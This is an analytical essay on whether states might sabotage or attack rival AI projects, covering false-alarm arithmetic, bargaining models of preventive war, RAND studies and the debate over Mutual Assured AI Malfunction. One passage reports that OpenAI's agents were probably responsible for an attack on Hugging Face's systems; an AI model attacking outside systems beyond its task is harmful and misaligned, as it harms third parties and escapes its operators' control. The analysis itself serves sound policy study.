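Suppose a developer is training a model for 145 days and plans 60 days of safety tests afterwards. If nobody interferes, the project has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. A rival state tries to stop the project. The percentages in the table are invented, and they leave out the risk of war.

| Outcome | What happens | Risk of a serious accident |
|---|---|---|
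| No interference | The developer finishes training and all the tests | 10% |
| Clean stop | The project ends for several years, though others continue their work | 4% |
| Partial disruption | The developer loses 25 days, then cuts testing from 60 days to 35 to release on time | 13% |
| Failed disruption | The developer catches the intruders, loses no time, but hurries and stops sharing safety research | 12% |

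Partial disruption is riskiest because the developer still gets its model but may not know whether the attacker changed anything else. The developer could limit the danger by returning to a checkpoint that it can prove nobody altered and by keeping the full 60 days of tests. The attacker knows what it changed, but could not warn the developer without revealing how it got in.

If partial disruption is twice as likely as complete failure, an attack that does not achieve a clean stop adds an average of 2.7 percentage points to the risk. If *h* is that increase, *r* is the original risk, and *c* is the risk after a clean stop, the attack lowers the total risk when the chance of a clean stop is greater than *h* / (*r* − *c* + *h*). In the example, that is 2.7 / (10 − 4 + 2.7), or about 31%.

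The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance of a clean stop needed |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| The developer soon restarts elsewhere, so a clean stop lowers the risk only to 8% | 57% |
| The project was more dangerous: 30% without an attack, 12% after a clean stop | 13% |
| The project was nearly harmless: 1% without an attack, 0.4% after a clean stop | 82% |

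The most important fact is therefore how dangerous the project already was. Unless a state is almost sure it can stop a nearly harmless project cleanly, attacking it will probably create more risk than it removes. But satellites and chip records reveal a project's size much better than its danger.

The attacker also needs to know whether the developer has spare chips, uncorrupted copies of its work, and competitors who would soon build the same thing. Stopping the project cleanly achieves little if a less careful company takes over. The delay is more useful if developers spend it on safety research or governments use it to agree on rules.

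The developer's reaction is also hard to predict, but the attacker can influence it. A developer has a reason to pause and test its model properly if it believes that doing so will prevent further attacks, but it has a reason to hurry if it expects attacks whatever it does. The next attack may also be harder, because defenders can close the weaknesses that an earlier one used, as Barnett and Scher point out. In the example, a state with a 40% chance of a clean stop would lower the risk with its first attack, but if better defences then cut that chance to 25%, a second similar attack would raise the risk.

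## How suspicion can turn into conflict

A state that attacks a rival's AI project risks retaliation, and possibly war, whether or not the project was dangerous. It has to judge what the rival is doing from indirect evidence, such as satellite images and records of chip sales. Governments can misread this evidence even when their methods are good. Under some conditions, they also have a reason to fight when they read it correctly.

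### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the world has 1,000 large AI sites and 2% of them run a forbidden project. A detection method catches 90% of those projects and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other sites. It flags 18 of the 20 offenders and 49 of the 980 innocent sites, so only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27%, are right. Although the method misjudges only about one site in 20, most of its alarms are false because innocent sites far outnumber offenders.

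The result depends heavily on how common violations are, which nobody knows in advance. If 20% of sites broke the rule, the same alarm would be right 82% of the time. If only 0.2% did, it would be right about 3% of the time. Two analysts can therefore disagree in good faith about the same picture of a building. The one who already believes that the rival cheats often will treat the alarm as near proof, and that conclusion will rest partly on the earlier suspicion.

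False alarms accumulate with repeated checks. If an agency checks every site once a month, and errors are independent from month to month, about 450 of the 980 innocent sites will set off at least one alarm within a year. If the agency counts these alarms but ignores the months without one, it could conclude that its rival is cheating at hundreds of sites.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on competition between states, reports that American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely signaled a nuclear attack on numerous occasions. In September 1983, for example, sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to report the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Ground radar then detected no missiles.

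### Why a second check should be independent

Radar was a good check on the satellites because sunlight on clouds did not affect it. A second check on AI sites, as accurate as the first and as independent of it as radar was of the satellites, would confirm about 16 of the 18 correct alarms and repeat only two or three of the 49 false ones. About 87% of the sites that set off both alarms would be guilty. But a state that waited for both alarms would catch only 81% of offenders, down from 90%.

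Two methods are independent if an innocent site that sets off a false alarm with the first is no more likely than any other innocent site to set one off with the second. This is hard to achieve. A thermal image and an electricity meter both detect heavy power use, so a bitcoin mine could set off both. Records of chip purchases would be a better second check, because bitcoin miners use different chips than AI developers do. The table assumes that the second method always confirms 90% of correct alarms.

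| Share of the first method's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance that a double alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 5% (fully independent) | 87% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 40% |

If the second method merely copies the first, the chance stays at 27%. Intelligence agencies can mistake repeated evidence for independent evidence without noticing. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies had almost a hundred reports from an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Nearly all of the evidence for the laboratories came from him. Methods that share a weakness also make it easier for real offenders to hide. For example, an underground site with hidden cooling might escape detection by both ordinary and thermal satellites.

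A second, independent check is also useful when it finds nothing. If it clears a site that set off the first alarm, the chance that the site is breaking the rule falls from 27% to less than 4%.

If a government sees a 27% chance of a real violation and weighs only the harm of each possible mistake, it should attack when missing a real violation would be more than 2.7 times as bad as attacking an innocent site. Someone who thinks the forbidden project could kill everyone will put that ratio far higher. Knowing that most alarms are false therefore restrains only leaders who also take the consequences of a mistaken attack seriously.

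### Accidents that look like sabotage

The owner of an AI project can also mistake a fault for an attack. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a 145-day training run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about 6,800 times. If engineers never found the cause of 1% of these interruptions, 68 would remain unexplained, or nearly one every two days. A two-week diplomatic crisis would coincide with six or seven of them on average.

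Most of these failures would be too small to worry a government. A serious one, such as a model that turns out much worse than expected, is more likely to start an argument about who was responsible. Officials may then ask who gained from it, but that is a poor guide to responsibility because a rival gains from every failure of an important project, whatever the cause.

Investigators who look for intruders may find some, since a frontier developer is an obvious target for spies. Suppose sabotage causes 2% of serious failures, and foreign spies are inside the network in all of those cases and in 40% of the others. Finding spies then raises the chance that a failure was sabotage from 2% to only about 5%. But a government that has just lost an expensive model will see a foreign intruder in the same network as strong evidence of sabotage.

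The victim also has reason to fear sabotage, because an intruder who can copy weights may also be able to alter them, and the victim often cannot tell which the intruder came to do. In February 2024, American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, was preparing to disrupt US infrastructure. China denied responsibility. The agencies based their conclusion partly on the fact that the group's targets had little value for ordinary spying. That reasoning would not work at an AI company, which is an excellent target for both spying and sabotage.

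Spying from outside can be just as ambiguous. A state that studies a data centre's power lines and cooling equipment learns both how much computing the site can do and where to bomb it. If the owner discovers the spying during a crisis, it may expect an attack and prepare one of its own, even if the spies only wanted to know whether the owner was keeping to an agreement.

AI agents are another possible source of an attack. Four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems in July 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese state laboratory, officials in Beijing could have spent those days assuming that the American government had ordered the attack. They might not have believed OpenAI's explanation.

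The difficulty of assigning blame also protects real attackers. Karl Mueller discusses this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a very wide range of tasks. A large air strike would be obvious, but cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay hidden, and a state that expects to escape blame has less reason to fear retaliation. The victim can try to deter such attacks by retaliating on weaker evidence, but it will then punish innocent states more often.

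### Why a state might fight before it grows weaker

Two governments can agree on all the facts and still go to war. In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why, since war destroys things that both sides value. If they roughly agree on how a war would end, they could divide whatever is in dispute accordingly, without fighting. One of his answers is that they may not trust each other to keep the bargain. Robert Powell later argued that this problem is most dangerous when a large shift in power happens quickly, because a state that has become much stronger has little reason to keep the promises it made when it was weaker.

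A simple model shows when a declining state would attack. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 each year, and the winner of a war keeps it for good. Each state values next year's benefits at a fraction *d* of this year's, so the prize is worth 1 / (1 − *d*) in total. A war imposes a one-time loss of *c* on the declining state, whose chance of winning is *p*₁ if it fights now and *p*₂ if it fights later.

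Attacking now is worth *p*₁ / (1 − *d*) − *c*. If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rival needs to offer only as much as the declining state could then expect from a war, which is *p*₂ / (1 − *d*) − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *d* × (*p*₂ / (1 − *d*) − *c*), and the declining state attacks if

*p*₁ − *d* × *p*₂ > (1 − *d*) × (1 + (1 − *d*) × *c*).

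Suppose *p*₁ is 0.6, *d* is 0.9 and *c* is 3, so that a war costs as much as three years of the whole prize. The right-hand side is then 0.13, and the state attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 0.52. For example, a fall to 0.2 makes the left-hand side 0.42, so the state attacks, while a fall to 0.55 makes it 0.105, so the state waits.

The payoffs make the reason clearer. Attacking now is worth 3 in both cases. With a later chance of 0.55, waiting is worth up to 3.25, so a peaceful bargain is possible. With a later chance of 0.2, a war next year would cost more than it could be expected to win. The state would give up the prize without fighting, and waiting is worth only the 1 it receives this year. (The formula assumes that it would fight anyway and so makes waiting look even worse, but the state attacks on either calculation.)

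The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the same state's chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05 over eight years, it would not gain by attacking in any of those years, because each year's loss would be small enough for the rising state to make up for. A sudden breakthrough in AI is dangerous in this model because the rising state cannot hand over several years' compensation at once.

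### How little evidence an attack may need

The declining state may not know whether a suspicious site houses a project that would give its rival a decisive advantage. Suppose the state's chance of winning a later war falls to 0.2 if the project is real and to 0.55 if the site is harmless, and the state won't learn which is true until next year. All the other figures except the cost of war stay the same.

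| Cost of war, in years of the whole prize | How likely the project must be before an attack pays |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 11% |
| 4 | More than 26% |
| 4.5 | More than 44% |
| 5 or more | An attack never pays |

A single alarm with a 27% chance of being right would be enough for the state to attack if the harm from war is set at 3, and only just enough if it is set at 4. The state could calculate correctly and still attack a site it knew was probably innocent. If an independent second check, such as another satellite pass or a set of chip records, cleared the site, the chance that the alarm was right would fall below 4% and the state would wait in both cases.

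These thresholds are low because waiting is only slightly better than fighting, even when the site is innocent. States with less to quarrel about would need much stronger evidence. Between nuclear powers, the damage from a full war would far exceed the value of five years of whatever they dispute, so neither has a reason to start one on purpose. Attacks that seem to carry little risk, such as secret sabotage or a strike on one remote building, are more tempting. But the victim may retaliate harder than expected, and the attacker would learn this only after attacking.

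### What the model leaves out

In the model, war settles the outcome permanently, but sabotage usually only causes a delay. A developer that loses 25 days of a training run can still succeed later, and other companies may continue in the meantime. An attack that only delays the shift in power is worth much less to the attacker than one that prevents it. An attacker that has to repeat the sabotage every year also spends resources and risks war each time.

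The simple model also lets only one side choose whether to attack, but the rising state can hide its project or strike first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study two rivals that both have such choices. When they play only once, they sabotage each other, because neither can do better by holding back alone. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. Root then adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both states, including misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals, which can make cooperation worthwhile. The simple model leaves out these dangers because it assumes that the prize survives and that somebody will enjoy it.

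Leaders also do not know the probabilities in this calculation. According to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of a paper from the American research organisation RAND, uncertainty about AGI can strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks. In the table above, uncertainty added to the pressure because a small chance of a terrible loss was enough to justify an attack. A leader who doubts that the attack will work is more likely to avoid the risk.

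Even the harm from a war depends on how the victim interprets what happened. RAND's *Understanding Escalation* identifies 15 factors that affect whether an action is likely to escalate a conflict, from the character of the action to the wider geopolitical situation. It finds that the risk depends on perception and cannot be reduced to a single number. An attacker might consider a strike on a data centre's power supply limited, while the victim takes it for the first move in an invasion. The thresholds in the table therefore help show which facts matter, but a government could not find its own situation in the table.

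The most hopeful possibility the example leaves out is that the states could bargain over the shift in power itself. The rising state could remove the reason for war by limiting its project so that its rival's chance of winning stayed above 0.52. But the rival would have no more reason to trust a bare promise to do this than any other promise, so the rising state would have to let it check that the limit was real.

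### When RAND thinks a preventive attack is likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AGI, examining whether states might go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals. RAND's version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same general argument. *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025), quotes the conditions the study sets out.

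Burdette and Demelash expect preventive attacks mainly when a state foresees a large shift in power that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and also believes that force is a cost-effective way to avoid this. They look at four things:

- the size, speed and other characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what those actions would cost
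- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including extreme demands from the rival once it is stronger

The simple model includes the first three in some form but assumes hostility, which matters a great deal in practice. The United States did not consider attacking Britain when Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, even though the British bomb reduced American power in a narrow sense.

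According to the study, the risk is higher if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. It is higher still if they expect rapid change and think that whoever gets AGI first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This is plausible because four conditions would all have to favour an attack. If each had a 40% chance of doing so, and they were independent, all four would favour an attack less than 3% of the time. But they are related, because one strong belief could push several of them in the same direction. A leader who is convinced that AGI will be overwhelmingly powerful will probably expect a larger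 shift in power and accept higher costs to prevent it, and may also find it harder to believe that the rival will be restrained.

The study also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Although the state without AGI has more to fear, a state that already has it may be able to attack more effectively and with smaller losses. To use invented numbers, a leader with AGI might have a 0.8 chance of winning a war, with losses of 1, and its chance might drop to 0.5 when its rival catches up. In the model, attacking is then worth 7 to the leader and waiting is worth at most 4.6. A state without AGI might have only a 0.45 chance of winning, with losses of 4. Even if its chance would soon fall to 0.2, waiting would be worth more (1) than attacking (0.5).

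This finding has limited historical support. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans urged a preventive war to keep it that way, but the government did not attack the Soviet Union. This is only one case, and the country had few nuclear weapons at the time, but it suggests that leaders can expect an enemy to end their monopoly and still decide against war.

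Clark concludes that future conflict over AI probably depends on whether national leaders are "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI will transform the world. Advisers who tell governments how powerful the technology may be could therefore make an attack more likely. But in the study's framework, even a leader who believes every prediction about AGI might hold back because an attack would fail or not be worth the consequences. Advisers can explain these limits along with the likely power of AGI, which is better than keeping leaders ignorant.

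For the case where developing AGI requires enormous amounts of computing, the study recommends dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, to make attacks less attractive. Such sites are also harder to observe, so a rival would have more reason to be suspicious, even though it would have fewer good opportunities to attack. Which effect mattered more would depend on how much the rival could still find out.

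### Whether a faster race would be safer

In the essay collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about which stage of AI development is most dangerous. Kreps thinks it is the long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable, because states would share an understanding of the risks. Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous. He writes that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

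Kreps is probably right about transparency but wrong about speed. Clearer information would reduce false alarms and mistaken blame however fast development moves. Faster development would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also make the same change in power happen in less time, and the bargaining model suggests that sudden changes are the ones states fight over. A fast, secret race would combine both problems. Rivals that fear each other may also be unwilling to open their laboratories just when the race is fastest.

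Fearon offers a different reason for calm. He doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. In his view, a plan to destroy or block all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons would be immensely complex, and nobody could test it in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or deliver the weapons in other ways. If he is right, even a state that falls far behind in AI can deter an invasion, so its future is less bleak than the figure of 0.2 in the example implies.

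But leaders act on their own beliefs. Mueller points out that a government may attack because it fears a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Fearon's argument can therefore prevent a war only if leaders have heard it, find it convincing, and still trust it in a crisis, when some of their advisers may be telling them that the rival has found a way around every countermeasure.

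### What RAND's crisis exercises found

RAND has used its Day After AGI exercises to study how officials might react in a crisis. The exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. Each scenario presents an acute crisis that also suggests where AI may be heading. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the participants work out what the crisis means and recommend a US government response.

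In a scenario directly relevant to preventive attack, participants who saw an advantage in being first to reach AGI wanted a more aggressive American response, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). This fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that expectations about a lasting lead drive the pressure to act. The participants all faced the same imaginary events, so their views differed partly because of what they already believed about the technology.

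*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another exercise, in which participants needed to establish who, or what, was responsible for a crisis. The participants put most weight on preparing beforehand, through the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks rapidly, tougher critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. These preparations could also help prevent mistaken blame. A government is under less pressure to guess the cause of a failure if it can investigate within hours, and it can more easily wait for the result if its power and water systems still work.

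The exercises are better at showing how people argue than at predicting what governments will do. Four runs are too few to tell how often a real committee would choose force. Participants know that nobody will die if they choose badly, which might make them bolder than real officials, although they are also free of the fear and exhaustion of a real crisis. Because the format simulates an American committee, it cannot show how leaders in Beijing would interpret the committee's decisions. Misunderstandings between governments are a large part of the danger, so an exercise with separate American and Chinese teams would test that danger more directly.

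### Preparing to stop a Chinese project

Some American analysts want their government to plan for intervention now. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes on competition with China over AGI. The report starts from the premise that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines the choices that the United States and China would then face.

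The report's most contentious recommendations concern what to do if China is ahead. It calls for a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Neither recommendation is a call to attack. The report also asks for better ways to track the resources that go into AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and for diplomatic channels with China. The two governments have since announced one such channel, for AI incidents.

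The case for such an exercise is reasonable. If American intelligence agencies reported that China was about to build AGI, the president would have to decide whether to intervene, and it would be better to have considered the question calmly beforehand. An exercise might also show that every option is bad, which would be useful to know before someone hastily proposes one.

Several of the report's other findings weaken the case for intervening. It says that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes be unworkable. It describes China's approach as mixed, with AGI gaining importance but not guiding the AI community as it does in Silicon Valley. The report also divides the future into phases, from both states pursuing AGI to both having it, and warns that these may blur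 together if nobody can observe when AGI emerges. A government that could not tell which phase it was in would not know when to act on its plan.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher's response to MAIM, raises practical objections to attacking AI projects. These objections also apply to a plan to stop China. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

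The objection about hundreds of targets is strongest if China's project is spread across the country. If the project depended on one enormous data centre, a much smaller attack might delay it. The objection about intelligence is harder to answer, because an attack on a single site needs better information than a national campaign. The attacker has to know that it has found the right building.

Preparation can also alarm the country it is aimed at. China's government could read about an American exercise and conclude that the United States was rehearsing an attack, particularly if it had recently found American spies in its networks. Secrecy would prevent this only until the exercise leaked, and a leaked exercise would look worse than a published one. The United States could reduce the problem by saying publicly that it is studying diplomatic and economic options as well as force.

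The proposal to steal AGI from China is less violent than bombing a data centre, because a successful theft would narrow China's lead without destroying anything. But it could still provoke conflict. If Burdette and Demelash are right that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI, stealing from a country that has just obtained such a monopoly would be particularly dangerous. China might respond to an attempted theft as it would to an attack, especially if it could not tell whether the intruders had come to copy the weights or to corrupt them.

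*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled military capabilities. The strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as possible, whoever reaches AGI first, and it does not depend on stopping anyone. In the bargaining example, a declining state would lose its reason to attack if countermeasures kept its later chance of winning at 0.55 instead of letting it fall to 0.2. Countermeasures would also make false alarms less dangerous, because a state that expects to survive its rival's success can take time to check whether an alarm is true.

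Resilience has drawbacks that an attack would not. A state would have to pay for its defences for years without knowing which threats would appear, and a rival might mistake some of those defences for preparations to attack. Resilience also does little to ease the fear that a foreign developer will lose control of its system, because such an accident could harm countries that were never in the race. A government with that fear would still want some say over what the developer was doing.

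## Whether the threat of sabotage keeps the peace

A government that wants a say in a foreign AI project can threaten to sabotage it. According to the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states that can all make this threat will each hold back from the most dangerous projects, so nobody will have to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM mainly as a description of the situation the great powers are entering, and deny that they are calling for attacks on foreign data centres, but they also advise governments on how to keep the situation stable. The policy analysts Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, therefore find it unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. It is both, and the forecast could be right even if the recommendation is bad, because states might behave as the theory predicts and start a war by doing so.

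### Why nobody would try to get ahead

Suppose a state tries to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone else. Its rivals are in danger whether or not it keeps control of the AI. Losing control could threaten everyone, while a state that kept control could use the AI to develop weapons that leave its rivals at its mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might be able to wreck another country's infrastructure with a cyberattack but would still have to fear that country's nuclear missiles, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear them.

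The rivals can see the project because it needs enormous data centres, and they can disable it far more cheaply than the state can protect it. They would rather sabotage it than submit. The state knows this, and that a single frightened rival is enough to wreck the project, so it does not attempt the project. The theory requires governments to understand their position, but it does not require a treaty.

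The attempt would probably involve what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the AI systems would do a decade's work in a year. During a six-month head start over its rival, a country would make as much progress as it previously would have made in five years.

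Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world. In 2025, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. A country that fell behind could steal the leader's model or protect its nuclear weapons well enough to keep a deterrent. A reader replying beneath their article accepts that a small gap would give states less reason to attack, but argues that a recursion could turn a small gap in time into a large one in capability. Nobody can safely test in advance whether it would.

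### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Under MAD, both sides can have nuclear weapons and each threatens to retaliate only if the other uses them, whereas a state relying on MAIM threatens to act before its rival has the capability. That state has to keep judging whether its rival's research has gone too far, while a nuclear power can leave its missiles in their silos for decades without deciding whether to use them.

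Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his view, the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, answered several critics in September 2025 in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits. They accept that MAIM is about prevention, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and conclude that critics should not judge it by the standards of MAD. Wildeford and Delaney had listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including clear attribution of an attack and weapons that survive a first strike, and found four of them missing from MAIM and three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage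 stops a project whether or not its owner can retaliate or knows who did it.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about retaliation but only partly right about attribution. An anonymous attack can stop a project, but it cannot serve as a warning against trying again if the owner blames faulty chips or the wrong country. They also want early, limited attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, while the original paper recommends attacks that could pass for ordinary training failures, and the same attack cannot do both. Iran is an awkward precedent too, because it kept enriching uranium through years of threats and sabotage.

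A threat deters only if the target knows which act is forbidden and the state making the threat can detect that act in time. The target must also believe that the other side will carry out the threat, that the damage will outweigh any gain from the act, and that others will leave it alone if it holds back.

### A forbidden act that happens by degrees

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI development happens in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their theory does have a threshold, the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation by itself. They say disruption is clearly justified at that point.

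The threshold is clear when research is fully autonomous but unclear as it approaches that point. Suppose AI systems do 95% of a company's research and people spend an hour each morning approving their plans. The company could truthfully deny that the work is fully autonomous, but a rival government could reasonably be as frightened as if it were.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack that did enough damage to critical infrastructure. They have not said how much damage would be enough, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Laws often require people to be "reasonable" without defining the word, and people still obey them.

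These comparisons have limits. Everyone would notice a national blackout, and foreign governments may have several reasons not to cause one, but automating another part of AI research is profitable and easy to keep private. Courts can rule on what is reasonable, but no court that both sides accept could rule on whether a laboratory had crossed the line. Governments could agree on a definition of the line, which would have to cover how much of the work people must direct, but they would still need to get inside the laboratory to apply it.

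Mazarr doubts there will be any single moment worth attacking. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances at different times in different fields, with many of them needing years of testing and manufacturing before they become useful. If he is right, states will have no clear target, but they will also have less reason to attack. Waiting for small advances to add up would be dangerous, however, if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion could quickly leave everyone else behind. They and Mazarr disagree about how the technology will develop, and neither side can prove its case from past progress alone.

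### Whether a rival would notice in time

In an analysis of MAIM's requirements, David Abecassis of MIRI argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence. A government that needed a month to confirm its suspicions would then be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. They suggest that states could set earlier thresholds with wider safety margins if the shorter estimates prove right.

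An earlier threshold allows more time but also covers more harmless research. A threshold based on the size of a data centre is the easiest to observe, but Jason Ross Arnold pointed out in AI Frontiers that states cannot reliably observe progress towards superintelligence itself.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related problem, which Mazarr restates in his later essay. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to prevent the attack. The threat might therefore encourage the leader to finish quickly and secretly, whereas the theory depends on the leader stopping. The strength of this temptation depends on how long the last stage takes, so the argument again depends on Abecassis's factual question.

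### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Chinese leaders who wanted to sabotage an American project would have to consider how the United States might respond. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of future American domination to an immediate risk of nuclear war. The United States could also promise massive retaliation, fortify its data centres and hide its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

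They also point out that governments regard training an AI system as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that spies and military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's technology. That is probably true, but such preparation is routine for them, and a political leader who might have to explain the consequences would decide whether to attack.

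The Iranian and Ukrainian strikes of 2026 are weak evidence about whether the threat of sabotage keeps the peace, because MAIM would require China or the United States to attack a nuclear power's research in peacetime.

A successful cyberattack would be much less provocative than a missile, so MAIM is more credible if hackers can sabotage an AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether they will be able to. A large AI project may have enough AI systems finding and fixing flaws in its software to resist even a skilled foreign intelligence agency. They also note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and the threat would become harder to believe and more dangerous to carry out.

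Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if each side's leaders believe the other side regards advanced AI as either extremely dangerous or decisive, and is therefore willing to attack. A leader who thinks these fears are exaggerated will take the threat for a bluff. These beliefs can change, so a president may dismiss a threat that their predecessor found credible.

### Whether the threat is large enough

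Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or refuses and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. Abecassis similarly doubts that sabotage would hurt a determined rival enough to deter it.

A short calculation shows how much this objection depends on what else is at stake. Let *r* be the value of holding back, *w* the value of a successful attempt to get ahead, *s* the value of an attempt that rivals stop, and *q* the chance that they stop it. Trying is worth *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *w* on average. The threat therefore deters if

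*q* > (*w* − *r*) / (*w* − *s*).

If holding back is worth as much as a stopped attempt (*r* = *s*), the right-hand side is 1, and even a 99% chance of sabotage would be too low to deter the state. The threat can deter only if a stopped attempt leaves the state worse off than holding back would. The figures below are invented, and a successful attempt is worth 100 throughout.

| Value of holding back | Value of a stopped attempt | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
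|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Certainty, and even then it makes no difference |
| 20, from ordinary AI services that rivals leave alone | −10, after losing a data centre | More than 73% |
| 50, from those services and shared benefits | −10 | More than 45% |
| 20 | −100, after attacks on targets besides AI | More than 40% |

To stop an attempt, rivals have to notice it, decide to attack and succeed. If each step has a 90% chance once the previous one has happened, the overall chance is 73%, which barely meets the chance required in the second row. If each step has an 80% chance, the overall chance is only 51%. Rewarding restraint lowers the required chance about as much as the far harsher punishment in the last row does, but without a wider war.

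Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful if a state raced despite the threat. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the methods that frightened its rivals most. Limited attacks would show that those rivals were serious, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal the state's intentions. These are real advantages, but they come from slowing a race and don't show that the threat would prevent one. They also depend on repeated sabotage, which could leave a developer with a less safe system than it would have built without interference. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a state expecting such a response would try for dominance at all costs, but this is an untested judgement about how leaders would behave.

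### Whether restraint buys safety

A threat also fails if the target expects to be attacked whether or not it holds back. Suppose that, in the second row of the table, a state that holds back still faces a 30% chance of sabotage because its rival misreads the evidence or wants a commercial advantage. The average value of holding back falls from 20 to 11, and the chance of stopping a real attempt must exceed 81% for the threat to deter. Better detection therefore helps by catching more projects that break the rule and reducing attacks on those that comply.

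In Root's game, two rivals that play only once sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Each state benefits from sabotage itself, so holding back does not protect it from attack. Adding powerful new weapons or repeated encounters makes the rivalry worse, although repetition often helps players cooperate in other games. MAIM needs states that would attack a dangerous project but leave other projects alone, and Root's results suggest that states may not show that restraint.

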